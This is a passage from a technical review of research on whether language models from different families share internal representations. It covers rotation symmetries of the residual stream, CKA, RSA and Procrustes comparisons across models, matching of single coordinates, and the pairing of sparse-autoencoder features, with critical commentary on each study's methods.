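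Nielsen and colleagues built a numerical test in which they increased the length of the unembedding vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

The models in the example differ greatly on unlikely labels. For a picture of a cat, A gives "dog" a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and B about 1 in 485 million. This barely affects the KL divergence, which weights each label by its probability. Language models give most tokens negligible probabilities after most texts, so two models can differ in this way on many tokens.

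It is less clear how often trained models resemble the construction. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final activations on ten classes. In one training run, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses. The two models had similar test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their activations was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so the outputs were not nearly equal, and fitting ten classes into two dimensions makes such rearrangements more likely. On synthetic data, networks with wider hidden layers had more similar outputs and activations.

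Models with close outputs do have similar activations if the distance between outputs also counts the unlikely tokens. The 2025 paper defines such a distance, called the log-likelihood variance distance. For each token, it takes the log-ratio of the token's probability to that of a reference token, rescales this to variance 1 across texts, and measures how much the difference between the two models' rescaled log-ratios varies. The distance is essentially the largest such value over tokens, together with a matching quantity for inputs. If it is at most ε, a dissimilarity between the two models' activations is at most 2dε, where d is the width. This dissimilarity is 1 minus the Procrustes score of the standardised log-ratios. At width 768, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.00065, whereas the distance between the two image classifiers was about 1.55.

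The 2026 follow-up uses a simpler distance D, the root-mean-square distance between the two models' logits. (Logits are the scores g_y·a, here centred to have mean zero over tokens.) It proves that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(dμ),

where μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of their d principal components. The bound is weak when that component has little variance. A small KL divergence guarantees a small D only if every token's probability stays above some floor. With 50,000 tokens, the floor is at most 1/50,000, and the resulting limit on D² is at least 23 million times the KL divergence.

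The difference between the two distances can affect whether individual concepts can be read out linearly. Nielsen and colleagues trained student image models to imitate a teacher whose final activations encoded both the species of a bird and an attribute such as crest colour. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence learned the species well, but linear read-outs of the attribute did little better than the chance accuracy of 3%. For students trained to match the logits, the best read-outs came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. The activations had only ten dimensions, and the teacher was explicitly trained to encode the attribute, so language models may lose less of this kind of information.

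### Rotations of the residual stream

The theorems of Roeder and of Marconato and their colleagues do not cover middle layers, because the later layers turn those activations into outputs non-linearly. The rotation symmetry that Elhage and colleagues tested does apply there. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short derivation. Suppose that a block reads the residual stream x and adds F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x) to it, where σ is a nonlinear function. Take any rotation Q, and replace x with Qx, W_in with W_inQᵀ and W_out with QW_out. The block now computes

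QW_out σ(W_inQᵀQx) = QF(x),

so the updated stream is Q(x + F(x)). The rotation cancels before it reaches σ. Attention layers work the same way, and rotating the embedding and unembedding vectors completes the change. RMSNorm, the normalisation in Llama and Gemma models, divides x by its root mean square, which a rotation does not alter. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this symmetry to run language models with 4-bit numbers.

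The symmetry covers only rotations and reflections, because stretching the stream would change its root mean square. All blocks share one stream, so the same Q must apply at every layer. If two training runs differed only by this symmetry, a rotation fitted at layer 4 would also align layer 8.

The symmetry explains why two training runs can end up in different coordinates, but it does not rule out other differences between them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes that trained transformers with the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Even deep networks without nonlinear functions have many solutions with the same output and minimal error, and a linear read-out can recover different information from their hidden activations.

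Nelson and colleagues prove a result that lies between the two positions. If two models have the same outputs and their remaining layers roughly preserve distances, their middle activations agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The remaining layers can stretch or shrink distances locally by a factor of at most 1 + L. If each layer can change distances by 5%, the square root is 0.32 with one layer remaining and 1.49 with twelve, so the guarantee weakens quickly towards the start of the network. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test.

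Several features of real transformers break the symmetry:

- **Normalisation gains.** After dividing by the root mean square, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and this step does not commute with a rotation. One can fold the gains into the next weight matrix, which restores the symmetry of the finished model. During training, however, each gain still belongs to one particular axis.
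- **Mean subtraction.** LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction with equal entries everywhere. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to absorb this step into the neighbouring weights too.
- **Coordinate-wise optimisers.** With plain gradient descent and no gains, rotating the starting weights would simply rotate the trained model. With Adam, rotated starting weights can lead to a different model.

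These effects may give separately trained models some axes in common. Consistent with this, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that original axes match across models better than randomly rotated ones.

### Predictions for CCA and Procrustes alignment

The table gives the population values that the theory predicts for two models with the same vocabulary and width.

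| Layer | CCA | Procrustes alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Early | No general guarantee from the outputs | No general guarantee from the outputs |
| Middle | All correlations are 1 if the models differ only by a rotation | Score is 1 if the models differ only by a rotation |
| Final | All correlations are 1 if the outputs are equal and diverse, and the mean is high if the logits are close enough | Any score is possible for activations read after the gains |

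At early layers, two models may still correlate strongly because they receive the same tokens. GPT-2 and Gemma each use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. If two such models have equal outputs and satisfy the diversity condition, the theory implies that their token embeddings, the input to the first layer, also match up to a linear map and a constant shift.

At the final layer, the predicted Procrustes score depends on whether one reads the activations before or after RMSNorm applies its gains. RMSNorm first scales all activations to the same length. If two models have equal outputs, the linear map between these normalised activations must preserve that length for every text. Given enough varied texts, only a rotation or reflection can do this, and the Procrustes score is then 1. The gains can lower the score by stretching the two models' axes differently, but the canonical correlations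 stay at 1.

If a middle layer had high held-out canonical correlations but a low Procrustes score, that would be evidence against the rotation hypothesis. The two models' activations would contain much of the same linear information, but it would account for different amounts of variance in each model, which a rotation of the residual stream cannot produce.

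## Comparisons of whole representations across model families

The theory guarantees agreement only under conditions that real models meet imperfectly, so researchers have to measure how much models agree. Four studies ran the same inputs through language models from different families and scored how well their representations matched overall. The main scores range from about 0.2 to almost 0.9, even though the studies cover many of the same families. Findings also conflict on whether models agree mainly on the broad layout of their inputs or on which inputs are neighbours. A fifth study, of vision and language models, bears on this question.

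### Sentences

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models. Eight were encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which read text in both directions, and two were GPT-2 models of different sizes. The other six were Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each row of a model's activation matrix was the average of its penultimate-layer activations over the tokens of one English sentence.

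Their main measure was representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience. For each model, they computed the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, defined as one minus the correlation between the two vectors. RSA is the Spearman correlation between the two models' lists of distances, so it depends only on the order of the pairs from closest to farthest in each model. With 10,000 sentences, each list has about 50 million entries. Like CKA, RSA involves no fitted map. The lists leave out each input's distance to itself, so the chance level, measured as the average score after shuffling the inputs, is exactly zero whatever the models' widths.

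On sentences from two web collections, the average RSA over model pairs was about 0.53. To find out whether this agreement also holds among similar sentences, Wu and Khosla introduced neighbourhood-weighted RSA. Let u and v be the ranks of a pair's distance in models A and B, and let W be a weight for that pair. The score is

Σ W(u − ū)(v − v̄) / √(Σ W(u − ū)² · Σ W(v − v̄)²),

where ū and v̄ are weighted means and the sums run over all pairs. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary RSA. In the main version, W is 1 if either sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise. The ranks always come from the full list. The score was about 0.10 with k = 50 and 0.31 with k = 2,000. Wu and Khosla conclude that models share a broad layout but agree much less about nearby sentences.

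The measure can give a higher score locally than globally. In a synthetic example with five clusters, the two models had the same arrangement within each cluster but placed the clusters differently. The score was 1.00 for the smallest neighbourhoods and 0.14 globally.

However, the chance level for small neighbourhoods is below zero, because the method keeps pairs that are close in either model. If two models are unrelated and ranks are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, half of the kept pairs have a rank near 0 in A and a random rank in B, and the other half have the reverse. This gives a correlation of −0.6. If the two models' distances instead have a rank correlation of 0.53 and follow a joint normal distribution, the same selection gives about −0.25. These figures are only a guide, because real neighbourhoods vary in density, which raises the score. But 0.10 may be well above chance, and part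 of the drop from 0.53 probably comes from the selection of pairs. Wu and Khosla report no shuffled scores that would settle this. They found the same pattern with weights that fade smoothly with distance, so the cut-off is probably not the whole explanation.

Another of their results suggests that the local score understates agreement. They generated 150 groups of 50 paraphrases and computed ordinary RSA within each group. The average was 0.50, compared with 0.48 among unrelated sentences. The paraphrases in a group are presumably close together in both models, yet the distances among them matched between models as well as the distances among unrelated sentences did. Agreement was lowest, at 0.33, in groups whose sentences shared a grammatical form but differed in meaning.

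#### How much of the agreement depends on meaning

Wu and Khosla also gave both models inputs with less and less linguistic structure, using 750 sentences per condition. Natural sentences produced the highest RSA, and replacing a single word with a made-up one left it at about 0.48. RSA was 0.38 for lists of content words in random order and 0.34 for sentences in which made-up words replaced the content words. Lists of made-up words, which have neither meaning nor grammar, still scored 0.31, about two-thirds of the RSA for natural sentences. One possible reason is that similar spellings produce similar tokens.

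The drop was larger when only one of the two models received altered input. In a separate set of 750 sentences, RSA was 0.47 for intact sentences and 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, but 0.22 when that model received the same words in scrambled order. Word order therefore affects the similarity between models by the penultimate layer. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched nearly as well as intact ones.

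Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor", or reversing the order of two sentences barely changed the score, but adding or removing a negation reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18. Wu and Khosla suggest that the shared geometry here reflects the logical interpretation. A simpler possibility is that the score depends on which words are present. Swapping "president" and "doctor" keeps the same words, so the average over the sentence's tokens may hardly move, whereas turning "a person" into "nobody" changes the words. The effect of negation grows through the middle layers, which is some evidence that vocabulary doesn't fully explain it. But Wu and Khosla acknowledge that their alterations may change several properties at once.

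Wu and Khosla repeated these tests with Procrustes alignment and with an unrestricted linear map, scoring each by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Both methods ranked the conditions in broadly the same order as RSA, so the main findings do not depend on comparing distances. The researchers also fitted each map on intact sentences and applied it, without refitting, to altered ones. The maps worked almost as well when roles were swapped but much worse when negation was changed. Scrambling the words lowered the scores of the fitted maps less than those of RSA, possibly because the maps can still recover which words are present.

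### Single words

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found much higher agreement using single words. They studied 23 base models (models not further trained to follow instructions) from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Models within a family share training data and tokenizers, so they compared only the 207 pairs from different families.

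The inputs were 1,456 English words, each a single token in all five families' tokenizers. Each word's activation was the average of the final-token activations over text snippets ending in that word. The representations were compared using debiased CKA, which removes the inflation caused by comparing each input with itself, so that unrelated models score zero on average. At 87% of the models' depth, the average score was 0.76. Clipping extreme values at the 95th percentile raised it to 0.88.

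The researchers mainly studied how activations affect the output. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer in which a small push most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at that position or later. To do this, they averaged the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the activation over many texts, which gives a matrix J. The word's vector is v = Jᵀu, where u is its unembedding vector scaled by the final normalisation's gains. In Yao and colleagues' terms, v is a read-out rather than a displacement, although the researchers who computed it also added these vectors to activations to steer models.

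Debiased CKA between these sets of vectors rose from 0.50 in the first block of layers to 0.78 at 87% depth. With shuffled words, the 95th percentile was 0.002, but about 0.6 is a more relevant baseline because much of the agreement does not require trained middle layers. The unembedding vectors alone reached 0.64. When the researchers replaced all the transformer blocks in ten models with randomly initialised ones and kept the trained unembedding, the score was still 0.57.

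Murphy and Brostow also subtracted the part of each similarity table that the unembedding vectors predict. The remainders still agreed at 0.54 in late layers, so the trained layers add agreement beyond what those vectors predict. Removing the part predicted by word co-occurrence and by GloVe, a set of word vectors trained on co-occurrence counts, reduced the original 0.78 only to 0.72. The study did not apply these controls to the raw activations, so it is unclear how much of their 0.76 agreement would remain.

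Similar tables of similarities are not enough to support most claims about shared directions, so a Procrustes fit is useful here. On the vectors for 6,000 words, the Procrustes score between language models in late layers was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for shuffled words. Treating 0.40 as the chance threshold gives a calibrated score of about 0.62. A rotation accounts for a large part of the relation between models but is far from exact. Whitening each model before fitting the rotation raised the average cosine between predicted and actual vectors for held-out words by 0.095, while removing each model's ten largest outlier directions lowered it by 0.016. Unequal scales along many directions therefore seem to cause more of the misfit than a few extreme directions do.

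Measurements show that a rotation fits approximately. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that this is because models trained on different data recover the same relations among concepts, and normalisation then leaves a rotation as the only possible difference between them. They leave tests of this explanation to future work.

#### Words in a fixed sentence

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, also compared 23 base models from six families. They placed about 300 words in sentences such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving w.", where w is the word, and read the activation at that word, averaging over its tokens if it had several. They compared words with one another only when the surrounding sentence was the same. They also compared 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 words, to see whether models agree on how the activation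 for one word varies across contexts.

In both cases, CKA was above 0.7 for most model pairs at matching relative depths, and fell modestly near the final layers. Hu and colleagues used a version of CKA that corrects for small samples, so these high values aren't simply chance agreement. CKA was substantially lower when they randomly reassigned words to sentence frames, and also lower between language models and older static word vectors. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but the same model appears in many of the pairs being compared, so these p-values understate the uncertainty.

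The comparison across Wikipedia passages keeps the target word constant, so agreement cannot come from both models telling apart different words, such as "dog" and "justice". But the passages differ in topic and in the words near the target, and two models could agree because of those differences alone.

Hu and colleagues then studied how a word's activation shifts when the sentence changes. For each of about 1,000 words, they subtracted its activation in a neutral sentence from its activation in one about, for example, feelings or sensory properties. No single direction explained more than about 15% of the variance in these shifts, but the relations among them were partly shared across models. Each word's shift in one model could be predicted from the shifts of other words that had moved similarly in another model, and these predictions were better than those made with shuffled weights.

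The shifts in more capable models were also more similar to those in the largest Qwen2.5 model. Across 16 models, the correlation between this similarity and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.78. The correlation between similarity and model size was only 0.31, which was not significant. But five of the 16 were smaller Qwen2.5 models, which probably share much of their training with the largest one, so the trend may partly reflect similarity within the Qwen2.5 family.

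### Ordinary text

A small independent study posted on an online forum had much less favourable results. It ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, code and other text, through six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. It took activations at nine depths in each model and computed debiased CKA for all 81 combinations of layers.

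For the four pairs of models from different families, the highest score across layer combinations was between 0.18 and 0.22, and the average was between 0.05 and 0.11. For two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the highest score was 0.91 and the average was 0.61. None of 500 shuffles matched the cross-family scores, even when the study took the best layer combination within each shuffle. The agreement across families was therefore real but weak. The Llama models' score of 0.91 came from their first layers, where two models with the same tokenizer and similar token embeddings should agree before they have computed much, but their final layers also reached 0.89.

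To test whether this agreement is useful, the study fitted a linear map between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on general text and used it to transfer classifiers trained on one model to the other. After the transfer, a classifier for sports news was 71% accurate and one for toxic text was 64% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. A sentiment classifier did no better than chance. Between the two Llama models, the sports classifier reached 97%, close to the 98.6% of a classifier trained directly on the receiving model. The study tested only one cross-family pair, so the result may not hold for others.

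### Why CKA can be 0.2 or 0.76

The low and high scores both come from debiased CKA, so model width does not explain the difference. The table lists how the four language model studies differ.

| Study | One row of activations | Layer | Measure | Control | Result across families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Khosla | A sentence, averaged over tokens | Penultimate | RSA | Altered sentences | 0.53 (includes some pairs within a family) |
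| Murphy and Brostow | A word, averaged over snippets | 87% depth | Debiased CKA | Shuffled words | 0.76 for raw activations |
| Hu and colleagues | A word in a single context | Matching relative depth | Unbiased CKA | Reassigned words, shuffling | Above 0.7 for most pairs |
| Forum study | A prompt from mixed text | Best of 81 combinations | Debiased CKA | 500 shuffles | 0.18 to 0.22 |

Model size explains little of the gap. Murphy and Brostow's sample includes models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. For their word vectors, CKA rose by only 0.05 for each tenfold increase in size, and most of the rise was below 1 billion parameters. The choice of layers makes the gap more surprising, because the forum study reported its best score from many layer combinations and that score was still the lowest.

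Averaging each word's activations over several contexts could raise CKA considerably. Suppose that a third of each model's variance comes from the current word and matches perfectly between models, while the other two-thirds comes from the surrounding text and does not match. Suppose also that each part is spread evenly over the same number of dimensions. CKA is then 0.20 for single occurrences of words. If we average each word over four unrelated contexts, the variance from context falls to a quarter, and CKA rises to 0.80. The models have not changed, but averaging has removed most of the variance from context, so the score now mainly reflects how well they agree about words. Real models do share some information about context, so the effect in practice should be smaller.

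Hu and colleagues got high scores without averaging over contexts. But keeping the sentence constant has a similar effect to averaging, because centring removes whatever the sentence contributes equally to every word. Their comparison across Wikipedia passages is harder to explain this way, and is the best evidence here that models from different families also represent context similarly.

Outlier coordinates lower CKA when only one model has them, although they can inflate a score when both do. If an outlier accounts for 90% of that model's variance, and the remaining 10% matches the other model perfectly across ten equal dimensions, linear CKA is only 0.04. Murphy and Brostow found outlier coordinates in the late-layer activations of 7 of 17 models, which is consistent with the increase from 0.76 to 0.88 after clipping. The forum study does not mention clipping, so outliers may have reduced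 its scores by an unknown amount.

Tokenizers may matter most. Murphy and Brostow used only words that are one token in every model, so both activations in a row represent the same word at the same point in the text. The rows in the forum study may not have matched in this way. Its linear read-outs predicted the next token with 67% accuracy from Gemma's activations and 75% from Qwen's. If both were predicting the same next word, they would have to agree at least 42% of the time, but the study put the ceiling for transfer between the two models at 10% because their next tokens for the same context agreed no more often than that.

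One explanation is that the study may have cut prompts after a fixed number of tokens, so that the two models stopped at different places in the text. The Llama models share a tokenizer, so they would still have stopped at the same place. In that case, part of the contrast between 0.2 and 0.91 would come from misaligned inputs, and the cross-family score would mostly reflect the topic and style of whole documents. This is an inference from a single figure, and the study does not report how it cut the prompts or reduced each one to a single activation.

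Single words do not always produce higher scores than longer texts. In Wu and Khosla's study, word lists scored lower than natural sentences. They averaged the many unrelated words in each list into one row, which makes the rows more alike. The score depends on how much the inputs differ in ways that both models represent, and a varied set of common words favours a high score. Only 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words met Murphy and Brostow's criteria, which required a single token in every tokenizer and excluded very short and very common function words.

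None of these studies compared the same pair of models on both kinds of input. A direct test would collect many occurrences of each word, match positions by character, and compute CKA before and after averaging over contexts. Until someone runs that test, the high scores support a claim about how models arrange common words, but the low scores should not count as strong evidence that models represent longer texts differently.

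### Global and local agreement

Wu and Khosla found that agreement is stronger globally than locally. Gröger and colleagues found that their calibration removed most of the trend in global similarity but left the trend in neighbour overlap, and concluded that models are converging locally rather than globally. These findings are compatible because Wu and Khosla measured how much pairs of models agree, while Gröger and colleagues examined how agreement changes as models become more capable.

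For example, suppose that a pair of weak models has a global score of 0.50 and a local score of 0.05, while a pair of strong models has scores of 0.50 and 0.15. Global agreement is higher than local agreement in both pairs, as Wu and Khosla found, but only local agreement increases with capability, as Gröger and colleagues found.

The two studies also measured local agreement differently. Gröger and colleagues used neighbour overlap, while Wu and Khosla compared the ranking of distances among nearby pairs. If two models give a sentence the same ten neighbours, the overlap for that sentence is perfect, even if the models rank the distances to those neighbours in unrelated orders. Wu and Khosla's low local score is in line with Gröger and colleagues' result for short distances, although that result came from comparing language models with vision models rather than with other language models.

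*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global is misleading. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, so a difference between the two measures could come from either property. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that two models have in common.

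They compared vision and language models using the same calibration as Gröger and colleagues, including the correction for choosing the best layers. The overlap between the models' neighbour lists generally increased with capability, as did the overlap between their spanning trees. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the scores fell and the trend flattened, both locally and globally. They conclude that models converge both locally and globally on which inputs are related, but much less on the distances between them.

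Two features of the method weaken this conclusion. First, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Although the tree connects every input, the overlap between two trees therefore depends heavily on local agreement. Second, the requirement on distances was strict. A shared link counts for exp(−|log D − log D′|/τ), where D and D′ are its rescaled lengths in the two models. With the middle setting, τ = 0.01, a link whose lengths differ by 1% counts for 0.37, and a 10% difference reduces this to less than 0.0001. The strictest setting is 100 times more demanding. Separately trained models could have very similar geometry and still fail the test at these settings. With the most tolerant setting, τ = 1, a link whose lengths differ by 10% still counts for 0.91.

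Murphy and Brostow provide some direct evidence on whether language models become more alike as they grow. For their word vectors, a tenfold increase in model size raised debiased CKA, a measure of global agreement, by 0.05 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.09) and the overlap of ten nearest neighbours, a measure of local agreement, by 0.07 (0.04 to 0.10). Most of the global increase occurred below about 1 billion parameters. These vectors describe effects on the output, so debiased CKA for raw activations may follow a different trend.

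## Comparisons of single neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

Rotating a model's activations does not change its CKA or Procrustes score with another model, so a high score does not show that individual coordinates have counterparts in the other model. To look for counterparts, researchers match individual units across models, such as coordinates of the residual stream, neurons inside a layer, or features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

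### Coordinates of the residual stream

De Varda and colleagues compared Pythia-160m with 12 other models. These included GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, a second Pythia-160m trained from a different random seed, and three sizes of Mamba, which is not a transformer. For each of 627 input sentences, they averaged a layer's activations over the tokens, leaving out the first token and any final punctuation.

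They used 60% of the sentences to match each coordinate of one model with the coordinate of the other that correlated most strongly with it, positively or negatively. They then measured how strongly these pairs correlated on a held-out 20%. Even if the two models were unrelated, the best of 768 candidates would correlate at about 0.17 on the sentences used for matching. The sentences came from passages of three or four sentences each, and the split could put sentences from the same passage in both sets, so the held-out scores may be slightly too high.

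To test whether the axes mattered, the researchers rotated one model's activations and repeated the matching. Any rotation of a high-dimensional space turns each of a set of perpendicular planes by its own angle. They drew ten random rotations and multiplied all the angles by a fraction α, which let them move in small steps from the original axes (α = 0) to fully random ones (α = 1).

The average held-out correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full rotation. The average drop was 0.021 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.027), or about 8% of the original correlation, and the correlation fell in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia-160m models had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

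The correlation of 0.25 that remains after a full rotation does not depend on the axes. Correlations like this can arise when two models share a few strong components that affect most coordinates. If one shared property accounted for a quarter of the variance of every coordinate in both models, and they shared nothing else, any coordinate in one would correlate at 0.25 with any coordinate in the other. Only the additional 0.021 is evidence of shared axes. It could come from slightly better matches across all coordinates or from close counterparts for a few. For example, a gain of 0.7 in 3% of the coordinates and none in the rest would raise the average by 0.021. The second possibility is worth checking because a few per cent of the coordinates in a trained model can take extreme values.

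De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that best matches individual coordinates, again scoring it on held-out sentences. The rotation they found matched better than the original axes in every pair, and its advantage over the original axes was much larger than their advantage over random ones. The search started from the original axes, so a better rotation may exist. They call the original axes "partially canonical", meaning that the axes are not arbitrary but are far from the best available. Earlier work they cite found that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in image-recognition networks and in sensory areas of the brain.

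The original axes also match some interpretable properties slightly better than random axes do. The average correlation with the best-matching coordinate was 0.054 higher for ratings of how strongly words evoke each sense, and 0.018 higher for whether a sentence is grammatical.

Most of the preference for particular axes develops during training. Between pairs of Pythia models that differed in random seed and data order, it averaged 0.003 before training, which was not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. One possible source is the neurons inside the layers, which do have natural axes. Lan and colleagues cite a 2024 study of GPT-2 models by Gurnee and colleagues, which correlated neurons pairwise and found evidence of "universal" neurons that recur across models. If a few neurons supply most of what a residual-stream coordinate receives, the coordinate may inherit their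 behaviour. Adam's coordinate-wise updates could encourage this. De Varda and colleagues propose this explanation but leave testing it to future work.

### Pairing features from two sparse autoencoders

Each SAE feature has a decoder direction, which is what it contributes to the rebuilt activation when it is active. Lan and colleagues pair features from two models by how strongly their activations correlate, and then compare the decoder directions to test whether the models arrange the paired features similarly:

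1. Run the same text through both models and record each feature's activation at every token. They used 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for Gemma.
2. For each feature in one SAE, find the feature in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with it.
3. Discard pairs that respond most strongly to padding, spaces or punctuation, pairs that share no keyword among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several features match the same one.
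4. Collect the decoder directions of the remaining pairs in two matrices, with one pair per row, and compare the matrices using SVCCA and RSA.
5. Repeat the comparison with the features paired at random.

Each row of these matrices represents a feature rather than a text. A high RSA score means that features with similar decoder directions in one model have counterparts with similar decoder directions in the other.

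Features were most similar across models in the middle layers. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was much lower, at 0.195, but far above its random baseline of 0.0004. For a later layer of Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B, SVCCA was only 0.3, although the paired features' activations had an average correlation of 0.66.

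Lan and colleagues then repeated the test within groups of related features. The table gives their SVCCA scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m. The last column is the average absolute correlation between two unrelated variables measured on n pairs, about 0.8/√n.

| Group | Pairs (n) | Matched pairs | Shuffled pairs | 0.8/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
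| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The shuffled SVCCA scores are surprisingly low. With 24 pairs and hundreds of coordinates, an SVCCA that kept most of the variance would score close to 1 for any pairing. The reported values are what one would expect if the calculation kept a single principal component from each model. This is an inference from the baselines, but it would explain the gap between 0.70 and 0.195 for the Gemma models. The SVCCA score would then measure how well the two sets of decoder directions agree along their main line of variation, whereas RSA uses all the distances between features.

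The matched scores are still far above the shuffled ones, so the pairing matters even among features for the same kind of concept. The exception is countries in the two 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, where the difference is not significant (p = 0.07, 21 pairs).

Steps 2 and 3 select for agreement, so these scores do not measure how much of the two dictionaries matches. Step 2 picks the best partner from thousands of candidates. Step 3 then removes 70 to 90% of the pairs in the Pythia and Gemma comparisons, and 93% in the Llama one. Lan and colleagues report that removing pairs that respond to punctuation and similar tokens raised the scores significantly. Filtering is reasonable because a feature without a counterpart cannot help show whether counterparts are arranged the same way. But the result then applies only to features that passed the filter, and two models could score highly even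 if most of their features had no partner.

The method pairs features by their activations and then compares their decoder directions, so the test is not circular. But the keyword filter favours features tied to particular words. If both models place their directions for "Monday" and "Tuesday" close together because the two words occur in similar contexts, the scores will rise without showing much about more abstract concepts. Random re-pairing also keeps the same selected features, so it does not account for how they were selected. A more complete null would mismatch the texts first, then repeat the pairing and filtering.

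### Two dictionaries for the same model

Two SAEs trained on the same model do not learn the same set of features. Lan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose as part of the evidence that a notable share of features is specific to one SAE. *RT-TopKSAE*, a 2026 proposal for improving SAE training, describes the underlying problem as non-identifiability, meaning that the same activations can be decomposed in several equally valid ways.

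When two models' SAE features fail to match, the cause may be the dictionaries rather than the models, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds share 60% of their features, and SAEs trained on two different models share 50%. The models may then differ very little, because most of the mismatch would occur even if they were identical. Any SAE comparison between models needs this same-model baseline. Comparisons of raw activations don't need it, because comparing a model with itself gives canonical correlations and a Procrustes score of exactly 1.

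### Sparse codes and raw activations

Two models can also look more alike when compared by their SAE features than by their raw activations. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, a 2026 manuscript from MIT, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy compared 30 sets of representations from language models, text-embedding models, image models and models trained on images with captions. They trained a separate SAE with 16,384 features on each set. For random samples of 1,000 captioned images, they measured how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours two models had in common, first using the raw activations and then the SAE features' activations, known as sparse codes.

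Sparse codes usually gave more overlap than raw activations, especially between a model of text and a model of images. The few exceptions were weak and mostly involved two models of the same kind of data, so the evidence that SAEs help is less consistent for pairs of language models. The ViT-MAE image models improved the most. Their raw activations agree unusually poorly with those of other models, and sparse codes removed most of that disadvantage.

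Bangachev and colleagues explain this by assuming that every input has a small set of attributes, which all the models detect. Each model represents an input as a sum of its own directions for those attributes, with its own weights, plus noise. If the directions overlap differently in two models, the distances between activations within each model will differ, even when both models detect the same attributes. An SAE that recovered the attributes would remove this difference.

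Sparsity may not be the only source of the extra overlap, although a search for agreement cannot explain it, since each SAE was trained on only one model. Before comparing the codes, the researchers removed every feature that was active on more than 10% of the inputs. Such features can make most inputs look similar to one another, much as a large average activation does. In a separate experiment, subtracting the average activation increased the agreement for every pair of models. The researchers do not mention subtracting it from the raw activations when they describe the sparse-code experiment, so part of the gain could come from removing what most inputs have in common. Comparing the sparse codes with raw activations after subtracting their average would test this.

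They also matched the features of each pair of models one to one, choosing the matching with the highest overall correlation, and repeated the search after shuffling the inputs. The real correlation was thousands of standard deviations above the shuffled average. This rules out chance, but shuffled scores hardly vary in large samples, so even a modest correlation could be that far above their average.

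In their account, noise should be greater for things a model has seen less often. Consistent with this, language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. Agreement fell roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, which is how estimation error usually scales. The trend persisted when they used only words that are a single token in every model. Comparing two models on common words will therefore tend to make them look more alike than comparing them on rare words.

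### One autoencoder applied to nine Pythia models

The boldest claim about shared features comes from *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by Jordan McCann, an independent researcher. McCann used nine Pythia-70m models trained from different random seeds, each with a residual stream of 512 coordinates. An SAE trained on one model worked very badly on the others. Depending on the layer, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75. (Explained variance is 1 minus the squared error divided by the total variance, so it is negative when the SAE does worse than predicting the average activation.)

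After a Procrustes rotation of the other model's activations, the same sparse autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of their variance. A much smaller transformer trained to match brackets gave similar results. McCann concludes that independently trained models have the same features, in coordinates that differ by a uniformly random rotation.

#### How much the recovery shows

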